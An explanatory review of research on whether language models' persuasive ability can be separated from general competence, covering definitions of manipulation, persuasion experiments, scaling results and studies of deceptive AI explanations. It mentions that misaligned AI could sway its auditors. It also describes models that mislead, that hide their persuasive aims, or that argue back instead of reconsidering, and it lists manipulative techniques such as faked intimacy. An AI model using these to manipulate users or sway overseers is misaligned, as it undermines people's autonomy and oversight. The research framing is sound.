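# Can persuasive ability in language models be separated from general language competence?

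## What separating persuasion from language competence would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. A current model can clearly explain who would pay a proposed tax, how much they would pay, and what the money is for. It can often also persuade a voter to support the tax. It is an open question whether a model could explain the proposal clearly but be poor at persuading voters.

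People who want the separation would like to have models that reason and explain well before, or without, models that can steer people. They worry partly about misuse, such as the phishing emails that Jones and Bergen (2024) describe in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They also worry about the models themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI now beats skilled human persuaders in text conversation, and they warn that a system with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit it. Giving up persuasive ability would also mean losing its good uses, for instance in health communication.

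### Persuasion, competence, scale and post-training

Persuasion is an intentional effort to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. Both definitions include honest argument as well as manipulation. Jones and Bergen add that a person can in principle resist persuasion, which sets it apart from coercion.

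Philosophers disagree on whether a language model can intend anything, which makes the word "intentional" hard to apply. Jones and Bergen describe one way to avoid this problem, which is to define intent through a model's behaviour or training. Under that definition, a model tries to persuade when an instruction or a reward for changing minds shapes what it writes. A model that lists the costs of a tax because a user asked for them is not persuading in this sense, even if the user changes their mind after reading the list.

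General language competence is the ability to write, explain, follow instructions and reason well across tasks, apart from any aim to change a particular person's mind. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides linguistic competence into a formal part, which is getting the form of language right, and a functional part, which is using language to get things done in the world. Its examples of the functional part include reasoning and making requests, but also cajoling and flattering. If persuasion is part of competence by definition, the two cannot be separated, so the more useful question is whether persuasion can be separated from other uses of language, such as explaining and reasoning.

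In practice, researchers use test scores as a proxy for competence. Dementaviciute and colleagues combine MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, with IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Neither measures whether an explanation improves a reader's understanding. A study could therefore report that a model's general ability "stayed the same" because both scores did, even if the model had become worse at explaining.

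Researchers measure a model's scale by its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or by the amount of computation used to train it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested models of widely different scales. The smallest had half a billion parameters and took about 7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Llama 3 405B, with 405 billion parameters, took roughly 5,000 times as many operations.

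Post-training follows this first large run and shapes how a model behaves in conversation. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate chosen examples, such as conversations that changed people's minds. Developers can also train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the reward model predicted how much each of a dozen or more candidate replies would change the listener's view, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

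### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how much they agree with a statement, having some of them talk with a model that argues for it, and then asking everyone again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the average difference the persuasive conversation made to people's agreement, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100.

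Suppose a thousand voters rate their agreement with the statement "The government should adopt the tax proposal", and the average is 45. A researcher randomly assigns 500 of them to talk with a model instructed to argue for the proposal, and the other 500 to chat with a model about gardening. The average rises to 57 in the first group and to 47 in the second, the control group. The persuasive effect is 57 − 47 = 10 percentage points. Without the control group, the researcher would have credited the model with 12 points, even though ratings rose by 2 points without any persuasion.

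Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, illustrates a shift of about 10 points with someone mildly opposed to beer who talks to a barman and leaves lukewarm about beer, still preferring white wine. An average shift of 10 points could also mean that every voter moved by 10, or that one in five moved by 50 and the rest stayed where they were.

The meaning of a measured persuasive effect depends on the control group. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instead gave their control group information cards that already favoured one side. Their comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, so a small effect would not mean that the model argued badly. The size of the effect also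 depends on when it is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in their 2025 study a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

### Ability, willingness and persuading unasked

Ability is how well a model persuades when it tries, and willingness is whether it tries when asked. A persuasion test that only gives the instruction and records the result mixes the two, because a model that declines to argue for the tax proposal and a model that argues for it badly both persuade nobody. Dementaviciute and colleagues score refusals as zero in their main analysis, because that describes the model as people encounter it, and then repeat the analysis without refusals to get closer to ability. The distinction matters for separability because training a model to decline changes its willingness but may leave its ability fully intact.

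A model may also try to persuade without being asked. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, measured this tendency in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and an evaluator recorded whether the model tried to persuade the user, though it had no instruction to do so. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on about a thousand truthful arguments on harmless topics, its rate of unprompted attempts rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy claims but barely changed on controversial claims (78% before, 77% after). They counted only attempts, so they did not measure whether the model became better at changing minds.

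In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely those tactics were to work.

Counting attempts is also difficult because it requires deciding what counts as one. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday advice conversations with five models and labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. Of 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of human comments on the same questions on Reddit. But the most common technique by far was the appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies. By that count, almost any explanation that gives reasons is persuasive. Most of those replies probably fall outside the definition of persuasion above, since nobody had asked the models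 to change a mind. Still, the audit shows how much the text of explanations and arguments has in common, which is a reason to expect separation to be hard.

### Three tests of separability

Persuasive ability could be separable from general language competence in measurement, in training or in removal. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another, so it helps to keep the three tests separate.

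Persuasion and competence are separable in measurement if persuasion scores do not simply follow competence scores. Researchers check this by giving the same models both kinds of test and comparing the rankings. They can also statistically remove the part of a persuasion ranking that competence predicts and check whether any consistent differences between models remain. This kind of separability is the easiest to test, but the results are also the easiest to misread. A weak correlation may arise because the test is noisy or because capable models refused the task. A strong correlation does not prove that the skills are inseparable, since developers may have been improving both at once.

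Separating persuasion from general language competence in training would mean raising or lowering one without changing the other. Researchers have mostly studied raising persuasion. For example, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025, *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*) trained models to choose better persuasion strategies and ran MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to check that the training had not damaged general ability.

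In the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, factual accuracy did not rise and fall with persuasion. Among open models, using a reward model to choose replies raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.89 points but persuasion by only 0.26, a change too small to tell from chance. Accuracy is only one part of language competence, though, and the experiments measured it within persuasive conversations. Neither method was intended to make a model less persuasive.

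The most demanding test is whether developers can **remove** persuasive ability from a finished model with little damage to its other abilities, and in a way that is hard to undo. A model would pass if it persuaded poorly even when it tried, kept its scores on reasoning and explaining, and did not regain the lost skill after a little more training. The last condition matters because anyone with a copy of an open model can train it further. Chang and colleagues did all their fine-tuning on a single graphics processor, and their longest runs took about four hours. If a similar amount of training restored persuasive ability, the removal would offer very little protection.

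Whether removal is feasible depends partly on how models organise their skills internally. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for "circuits", the small parts of a model that are enough to perform a given task. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five models, with half the tasks about linguistic form and half about functional skills such as reasoning. Circuits for formal tasks shared little with circuits for functional tasks, but also little with one another, so the low overlap does not by itself show a divide between form and function. A divide did appear when the researchers tested whether a circuit could perform a different task. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse was true of functional circuits.

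This separation is partial at best, and even a clean line between grammar and reasoning, if one existed, would not separate persuasion from explanation. Persuading a voter takes knowledge, reasoning and some grasp of what the voter thinks, all of which Mahowald and colleagues count as functional. Explaining the tax proposal takes much the same knowledge and abilities.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced a similar problem when using brain damage to tell whether two abilities are distinct. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, which is called a single dissociation, it may only mean that the impaired ability was harder and failed first. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a different injury has the opposite effect. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example. Patients with damage to Broca's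 area have trouble producing speech, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, make an argument about experiments on visual awareness that also applies to language models. Suppose persuasion and competence both depended on a single underlying quantity, *s*, and neither score ever fell when *s* rose. If one model then scored higher on competence than another, it would have more *s*, so its persuasion score could not be lower. A pair of models in which the more competent one is the weaker persuader therefore rules out this single-quantity explanation, provided the differences are larger than chance would produce.

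The table applies this to four models with invented scores.

| Invented model | Competence test, % correct | Persuasive effect, points |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 40 | 6 |
| Small, trained to persuade | 40 | 12 |
| Large, ordinary training | 80 | 10 |
| Large, explains well but persuades poorly | 80 | 2 |

The small model trained to persuade is more persuasive than the ordinary large model but less competent. By Schmidt and Biafora's argument, that pair alone shows that the two scores do not come from one source. But it doesn't help anyone who wants a capable model that cannot steer people, because the ordinary large model still moves its listeners by 10 points. Training has already come close to producing one half of the double dissociation, a strong persuader with weak general skill. The question about the tax proposal depends on the other half, the model in the bottom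 row, which reasons and explains as well as comparable models but persuades far less.

Even that model would not settle whether persuasion can be removed. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long line of work in which double dissociations appeared in distributed systems, including artificial neural networks, that had no separate component for each ability. A developer might therefore train a model that explains well and persuades badly but still find no distinct part to remove, and further training might bring the skill back.

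## How explanation, honest argument, persuasion and manipulation differ

A developer who wants to remove persuasive ability from a model has to decide which kinds of output to eliminate. Few people would want to lose clear explanations, many would want to keep honest argument, and most would want to eliminate manipulation first. A developer could in principle remove one of these and keep the others if they rely on different abilities, but if they are different uses of one ability, removing any of them would damage the rest.

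### One vaccine question, four replies

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether to vaccinate a child against a winter infection. The vaccine and the numbers here are fictional. Over one winter, 10 in 100 unvaccinated children catch the infection, compared with 4 in 100 vaccinated children. About 10 in 100 vaccinated children have a day of fever, and 1 in 100,000 has a serious allergic reaction. The chatbot could reply in four ways.

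| Reply | What the chatbot writes | What has changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral explanation | All of the figures, and what they leave uncertain | |
| Open argument | "I'd recommend it", then the same figures and the reasons why six fewer infections outweigh ten fevers | The aim |
| Selected facts | "It cuts the risk by 60%, and most children have no side effects" | The balance of evidence |
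| Deceptive appeal | "As a mother of two, I'd never wait. No child has ever had a serious reaction" | The truth of the claims, and the route by which the parent's mind changes |

With the neutral explanation, the chatbot aims only to answer the question, so it is not persuading. But even this explanation is not fully neutral, because the chatbot has to put some figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Some philosophers argue that since a doctor has to use one of these wordings, choosing deliberately is not manipulative. The entry disagrees, comparing the doctor to a passenger on a packed subway car, who cannot help bumping into people but has no excuse for deliberately bumping a rival for a job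 out of the closing door.

The open argument is rational persuasion, which openly engages a person's reasoning with arguments and evidence. The parent knows the chatbot's goal and can check its reasons against the figures.

The selected facts are harder to classify. Both claims are true, but the reply leaves out the fevers, the allergic reactions and the fact that 90 in 100 unvaccinated children stay well. A lawyer's closing speech is just as selective, but everyone in court knows which side the lawyer is on, while nothing warns the parent that the reply is one-sided. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, discusses nearly the same case, in which an AI system conceals evidence about side effects so that people will believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. He thinks we would intuitively call this deceptive, even though the belief is justified. Another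 of his examples is a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that will raise everyone's.

The deceptive appeal adds a false claim about safety and a false identity. The false identity does more to change how the appeal persuades, because it gives the parent a reason for trust that has nothing to do with the vaccine.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

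Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. One suggestion is that it bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hardly any everyday manipulation does this. A guilt trip still gives its target something to think about, and a parent who is falsely told that no child has ever had a serious reaction to a vaccine can still reason well from that premise. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

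Moti Gorin (2018) and Massimo Renzo (2025) reply that manipulation can work through a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it. Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Renzo argues that it exploits people's capacity to act on reasons so that they respond badly to the reasons they have. Both accounts cover the deceptive appeal, but they leave open which reasons matter, for instance the ones the parent knows about or the ones that actually exist.

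Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. A study that Jones and Bergen review shows that language models can hide their influence from most people. Participants wrote with a model that favoured one side of an issue. Fewer than 20% said it was biased, and only 30% did so when its bias went against what they already believed.

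Nagging is a problem for this account because everyone notices it. Radim Belohrad (2019) replies that the manipulator hides their intention, and Gregory Whitfield (2020) that the manipulator only needs to be able to plausibly deny it. Neither reply deals with a teenager who nags for a new phone and obviously wants one. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* also holds that manipulation harms people's autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that only empirical testing could show whether manipulative technology does so.

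On the trickery account, a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", as Claudia Mills put it in 1995. Robert Noggle (1996) extends the idea to emotions and attention, so even a true statement can be trickery if it makes people dwell on something unimportant. The selected facts about the vaccine could count as trickery for this reason. Emotional blackmail is the standard counterexample, because a friend who threatens to sulk may be entirely sincere.

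Mills also requires the manipulator to know that the reasons are bad, a condition that is hard to apply to AI. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that people generally think AI systems lack intentions, and suggests that unintended manipulation by AI may be a bigger threat than people using AI to manipulate on purpose. In an example from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an assistant built to satisfy its user may say things that make it seem more helpful than it is, without literally intending to create a false belief. One way to keep the trickery account is to follow Jason Hanna (2015) and ask only whether the reasons are bad, whatever the manipulator knows.

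Emotional blackmail and nagging fit better with the idea that manipulation is a kind of pressure, milder than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a patient who is not convinced by the case for a drug but takes it to avoid upsetting the doctor. A simple lie puts no pressure on anyone, but most supporters of this view claim only that some manipulation is pressure. Joel Rudinow (1978) combines the two ideas and defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle (2025) suggests that both kinds lead people into a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or emotion, or a choice against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any strict definition is possible, and thinks there is a gradual range from clear manipulation to clearly innocent influence.

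For language models, a workable definition of manipulation is persuasion that covertly bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, for example by deception. Its main weakness, shared with the similar hidden-influence account, is that it leaves out open nagging and pressure.

### Definitions written for AI

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasive and manipulative outputs without mentioning intention. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Even the neutral explanation of the vaccine could count as persuasion under this definition. An output is manipulative if it is likely to have the same effects by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts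 or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to impair people's decision-making.

The last condition matters because many mental shortcuts are useful. A chatbot that tells a parent most paediatricians recommend a vaccine relies on the parent's habit of trusting doctors. This would count as manipulation without the condition, which makes the remark acceptable as long as trusting doctors usually leads to better decisions. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body.

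Tarsney also leaves intention out of his definitions. He calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. He wants conditions that researchers could approximate. For example, they could give some parents all the figures and plenty of time, then compare their beliefs with those of parents who read only the chatbot's reply.

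Under this test, an honest mistake can count as deception. If the chatbot relied on a trial that turned out to be wrong, its careful explanation would mislead the parent, but it seems harsh to call that deception. Tarsney is willing to apply the word more broadly to AI than people apply it to one another, because he cares about the effect on the listener and because AI can produce misleading text on a scale that people cannot.

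A well-meant lie gives an odder result. Suppose fully informed parents would choose the vaccine, and someone falsely tells a parent that no child has ever had a serious reaction to it. The claim is deceptive, because an informed parent would not believe it, but it isn't manipulative, because it moves the parent towards the choice they would make if fully informed. On the trickery account, the same lie is manipulative.

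In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed a narrower standard, under which AI systems should avoid falsehoods they could have recognised. They suggested that users could uncover subtler deception by asking the system, for example, whether a day of independent research would change their minds. Tarsney replies that people who read an advertisement or a campaign message usually have no chance to ask, and that a capable system could discourage them from asking or answer misleadingly without saying anything false. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that European law has a similar gap, because the EU's AI Act ties manipulation to human purpose and so misses outputs that are accurate but misleading.

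Jones and Bergen's two definitions of intent, one based on a model's behaviour and the other on its training, can give different results. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who challenged analyses written by language models. The models responded with more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering, even when they were wrong. This would count as persuasion under the definition based on behaviour, because the models met each objection with more effort to overcome it, but not under the one based on training if nobody trained the models to win arguments. The journal version of Jones and Bergen's survey, *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), reviews models' "propensity to deceive" separately from their "capacity to persuade", treating deception as a tendency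 and persuasion as an ability.

### One ability, several uses

Most of these accounts separate the four replies by aim, truth, balance of evidence or route, and none separates them by skill with words. A chatbot that can write the neutral explanation already has the knowledge and most of the language it needs for the open argument, and it can produce the selected facts by leaving sentences out. This suggests that one ability can produce all four replies, and that the distinctions between them describe how a model is used rather than what it can do.

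However, definitions alone cannot show that manipulation needs no extra skills, because activities that differ in purpose can also require different ones. The law separates a burglar from a locksmith by whether they have permission to open the lock, but the burglar also has to avoid being noticed.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones. They gave it a dozen example explanations from a fact-checking dataset, followed by a news headline, and had it complete a sentence that began either "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". One opening led to an honest explanation and the other to a deceptive one. The researchers selected explanations for 28 headlines and found no significant differences between the honest and deceptive texts in length,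 sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. The same model could therefore produce either kind with a one-word change to its prompt and no special training in deception.

The researchers then tested the explanations on 589 people in the US. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from the AI, and could revise the rating. For 289 people the feedback was only a verdict, "true" or "false", while the other 300 also saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

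Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest explanations, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

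That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had not planned it in advance and measured how far a rating moved in either direction. Someone who already believes a true headline can't become much more confident when an honest explanation confirms it, but can become much less confident when a deceptive one contradicts it. The result may reflect people's initial beliefs more than any advantage of deceptive writing. The comparison with bare verdicts avoids this problem and shows that a false verdict had more effect when it came with an explanation.

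Danry and colleagues also checked whether each explanation, if true, would support the verdict. Deceptive explanations that failed this check raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than those that passed. There was no clear difference for true headlines. So deceptive explanations got at least some of their force from sound logical form, which honest explanations also need. Making a model worse at connecting reasons to conclusions might weaken its deceptions, but it would also weaken its honest explanations.

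An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), describes a second group of about 600 people who rated trivia statements. One of its printed examples is mislabeled. The researchers treat the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. They label the explanation deceptive, although it correctly says that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. The mistake does not affect the results for headlines, but it shows that sorting explanations into honest and deceptive depends on whoever labels them having the facts right.

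### Skills that manipulation might need

GPT-3's explanations were a sentence or two long, and everyone received the same texts. More elaborate manipulation may need skills that such an experiment cannot detect. El-Sayed and colleagues list techniques that involve much more than choosing what to say about a vaccine. A model might infer that someone is anxious and send them frightening messages. It might mirror the person's emotions, flatter them, or claim to depend on them emotionally. To keep up a false identity over weeks of conversation, it would have to remember both what is true and what it has led the person to believe.

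This is the best argument that the skills are distinct, and it has some force. Someone could explain vaccines very well and still be hopeless at faking a friendship. But many of the techniques on the list have honest uses. A good nurse notices that a parent is anxious and explains the risk of a reaction more gently. El-Sayed and colleagues say that trust and rapport support rational argument as well as manipulation. They rank personalization, fitting a message to what is known about its recipient, as the least harmful mechanism on their list. One of their examples is giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work. A model that could not recognise a person's fears would be worse at both manipulating and helping them.

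Even if some skills are useful only for manipulation, a model without them could still both explain and persuade. For example, it could argue openly for a vaccine and still leave out that the vaccine can cause fevers. Removing those skills might be a worthwhile improvement for people who mainly worry about false intimacy or emotional exploitation, but it would do less for those who worry about any system that can move large numbers of people towards a view its owner has chosen.

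El-Sayed and colleagues drew their list of techniques from earlier research and workshops with academics. The list is a guide to which techniques can influence people, but it cannot show whether a model could lose one and keep the rest. If manipulation relies on separate skills from rational persuasion, some models should be good at one and poor at the other. Researchers can check this by testing the same models on both.

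## Two experiments on model size and persuasiveness

Larger language models generally write, follow instructions and reason better than smaller ones. If they also persuade better, the gain could come from a separate persuasive skill or from the general improvement. Two large experiments have measured how persuasiveness grows with model size, the first using short written messages and the second using conversations.

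### Single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 25,982 US adults, recruited online in April and May 2024. The experimenters randomly assigned each person one of ten political positions, for example that the US should abolish the electoral college. About three-quarters of the participants read a message of roughly 200 words in which a language model argued for the position. Another 5% read a message written by human researchers, which had proved persuasive in earlier work, and the remaining 20% read nothing. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the position.

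The 720 messages came from 24 models, each of which wrote three per issue. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the most capable models of the time. Their developers had not published the models' sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each and checked that larger guesses gave similar results.

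The researchers gave all the open models the same post-training, which used 10,000 general examples of instructions and good responses and was not aimed at persuasion. They removed refusals from these examples, and the two commercial models complied with every request, so differences between the models reflect ability rather than willingness to comply.

A model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. To describe how the effect changed with size, the researchers fitted a rule of this form:

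*E*(*N*) = *a* + 1.26 × ln *N*

Here *E* is the persuasive effect in points, *N* is the number of parameters, ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is a constant. Under this rule, multiplying the number of parameters by *k* adds 1.26 × ln *k* points, whatever the starting size. A tenfold increase adds 1.26 × 2.303, or about 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.3. Doubling the size adds about 0.9 points.

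The returns diminish because each further 2.9 points requires ten times as many parameters. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion adds 63 billion parameters, and the next step adds 630 billion. Neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. No model significantly outperformed the human messages.

Even this rule may overestimate the gains from very large models. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain 2.9 points over one with 300 billion. A curve that levels off fitted the data slightly better and predicts a gain below 1 point. A power law, which fitted slightly worse, allows a gain of as much as 5 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences in fit were modest, so the data provide little evidence about models far larger than those tested.

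### What "task completion" explains

The researchers then looked for features of the messages that might explain why larger models did better. Length, variety of vocabulary, reading level, moral language and emotional language did not significantly predict how persuasive a model was. Only a score they called task completion did. A message earned one point each for having mostly correct spelling and grammar, being on the assigned topic, and arguing for the assigned side. GPT-4 scored the messages, after its scores matched those of human raters on 96% of judgements in a sample of 200.

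A dull and poorly reasoned argument can earn all three points, but many small models still fell short. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores. Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, while persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3.

The score can matter a lot. Suppose two models write equally good arguments, each of which moves readers by 8 points towards the side it supports. The first model always argues for the assigned side, so its persuasive effect is 8 points. The second misunderstands the instruction one time in five and argues for the opposite side, so its effect is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 points. It looks like a much weaker persuader, even though the models differ only in how well they follow instructions.

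When the researchers adjusted for task completion, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, concluded that size seemed to increase persuasiveness only to the extent that it improved task completion. The journal version more cautiously calls task completion a "potential mediator", meaning a possible step through which size affects persuasion, and warns that the score may stand in for other, unmeasured differences between models.

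Larger models were more persuasive, and the adjusted result does not contradict this. It suggests only that much of their advantage came from writing coherent messages on the right topic and the right side. Similarly, suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. If researchers compare only patients with the same blood pressure, the drug will seem to do nothing, because the comparison removes the change through which it works.

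The score also cannot distinguish between models that reach 3 out of 3, even if one is better at choosing arguments or anticipating objections. The adjustment therefore gives some evidence about why very small models fail, but very little about whether capable models differ in persuasive skill.

### Conversations

The second experiment is the 2025 conversation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science*. It consisted of three studies between December 2024 and May 2025. Across them, 42,357 UK adults took part, some more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political positions.

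Participants rated a position, explained their view in their own words, talked with a model for 2 to 10 turns, and then rated the position again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The model had instructions to persuade the participant without revealing that goal, using one of eight approaches chosen at random, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. Most of the control group talked with a model about something unrelated, such as cats or working from home. The study also tested personalization, factual accuracy and training for persuasion, but its analysis of model size leaves out the models that had that training.

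Some participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking with it. Among people who also answered a survey a month later, the conversation had an immediate effect of 8.8 points and the message 6.1. After a month, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points, so the conversation had lost nearly all of its advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find a clear advantage for interaction even at first, in two US studies on controversial issues. Those studies were smaller, so they could more easily have missed a difference of about three points.

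Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by training computation. Across the 17 models in their analysis of scale, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 1.59-point increase in the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). These models had very different post-training. Among only the open models to which the researchers had given the same general conversational training, the increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25).

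The table shows the results for these open models in the first of the three studies.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Training computation, 10²¹ operations | Persuasive effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 | 26 | 1.7 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 | 58 | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | 168 | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 | 336 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 720 | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 | 768 | 7.4 |
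| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 | 1,296 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 6,300 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 | 36,450 | 8.7 |

The gains are steepest among the smallest models. From Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B, computation rises 23-fold and the persuasive effect rises by 4.2 points. From there to Llama 3 405B, computation rises another 217-fold, but the effect rises by only 3.3 points. Most individual estimates have a margin of error of about a point, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The researchers kept a straight-line fit because a flexible curve did not predict the results clearly better.

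### Models with their developers' own post-training

Among models that had their developers' own post-training, persuasiveness showed no reliable trend with size. The estimated increase was 0.32 points for ten times the computation, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This interval is compatible with both no effect of size and an effect as large as the one among the open models.

The trend is hard to see partly because post-training makes a large difference. Qwen1.5-72B had an effect of 6.3 points with the researchers' uniform training and 8.7 points in its developer's chat version. In an earlier pilot for the single-message experiment, however, Meta's own version of Llama-2-7B was not significantly more persuasive than versions trained on 10,000 open examples. A developer's extra training may matter more in a conversation than in a short message, though the two comparisons also involved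 different models.

The newest models in the study show the same pattern. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, though the researchers treated the two as equal in scale. This difference of 3.2 points matches the gain that the trend across all models predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The March version also outperformed GPT-4.5, at 10.5 points, and Grok-3, at 9.1, which outside estimates suggest used about 5 and 12 times as much training computation as GPT-4o, respectively.

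Size may still matter in such models. GPT-4.5 was more persuasive than the older GPT-4o, and no one outside the companies knows how the post-training of these models differed. Those differences could hide a benefit from size. The study also includes no model released after May 2025, so its trends cannot show how much of a later model's persuasiveness comes from scale.

### Why the two slopes are not comparable

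The gain in persuasiveness was 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in parameters in the message experiment, and 1.6 or 1.8 points for a tenfold increase in computation in the conversation study. Because the two studies measure size differently, these figures don't show that messages benefit more from scale.

For the open models in the table, the computation figures equal 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a small model on a lot of text can therefore take as much computation as training a much larger one. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B took nearly the same amount, although Qwen1.5-32B has four times as many parameters.

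Converting the message experiment's slope from model size to computation requires an assumption about training data. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same amount of text, computation also rises tenfold, so the slope remains 2.9 points per tenfold increase. If the amount of text grows tenfold as well, computation rises a hundredfold, and the slope halves to 1.45 points per tenfold increase. The slope for messages could therefore be steeper or shallower than the slope for conversations.

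The experiments also differed in country, issues, model families and control groups. The smallest model in the message experiment had 70 million parameters, about a seventh as many as the smallest in the conversation experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation could benefit more from scale than single messages do, but these two slopes cannot show whether they are right.

### How much of the gain is persuasive skill?

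Nobody has shown whether task completion also explains the results for conversations. In two of the three studies, the researchers asked participants whether the model had used correct English, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. However, none of the 170 tables or ten figures in the supplement adjusts the effect of model size for their answers.

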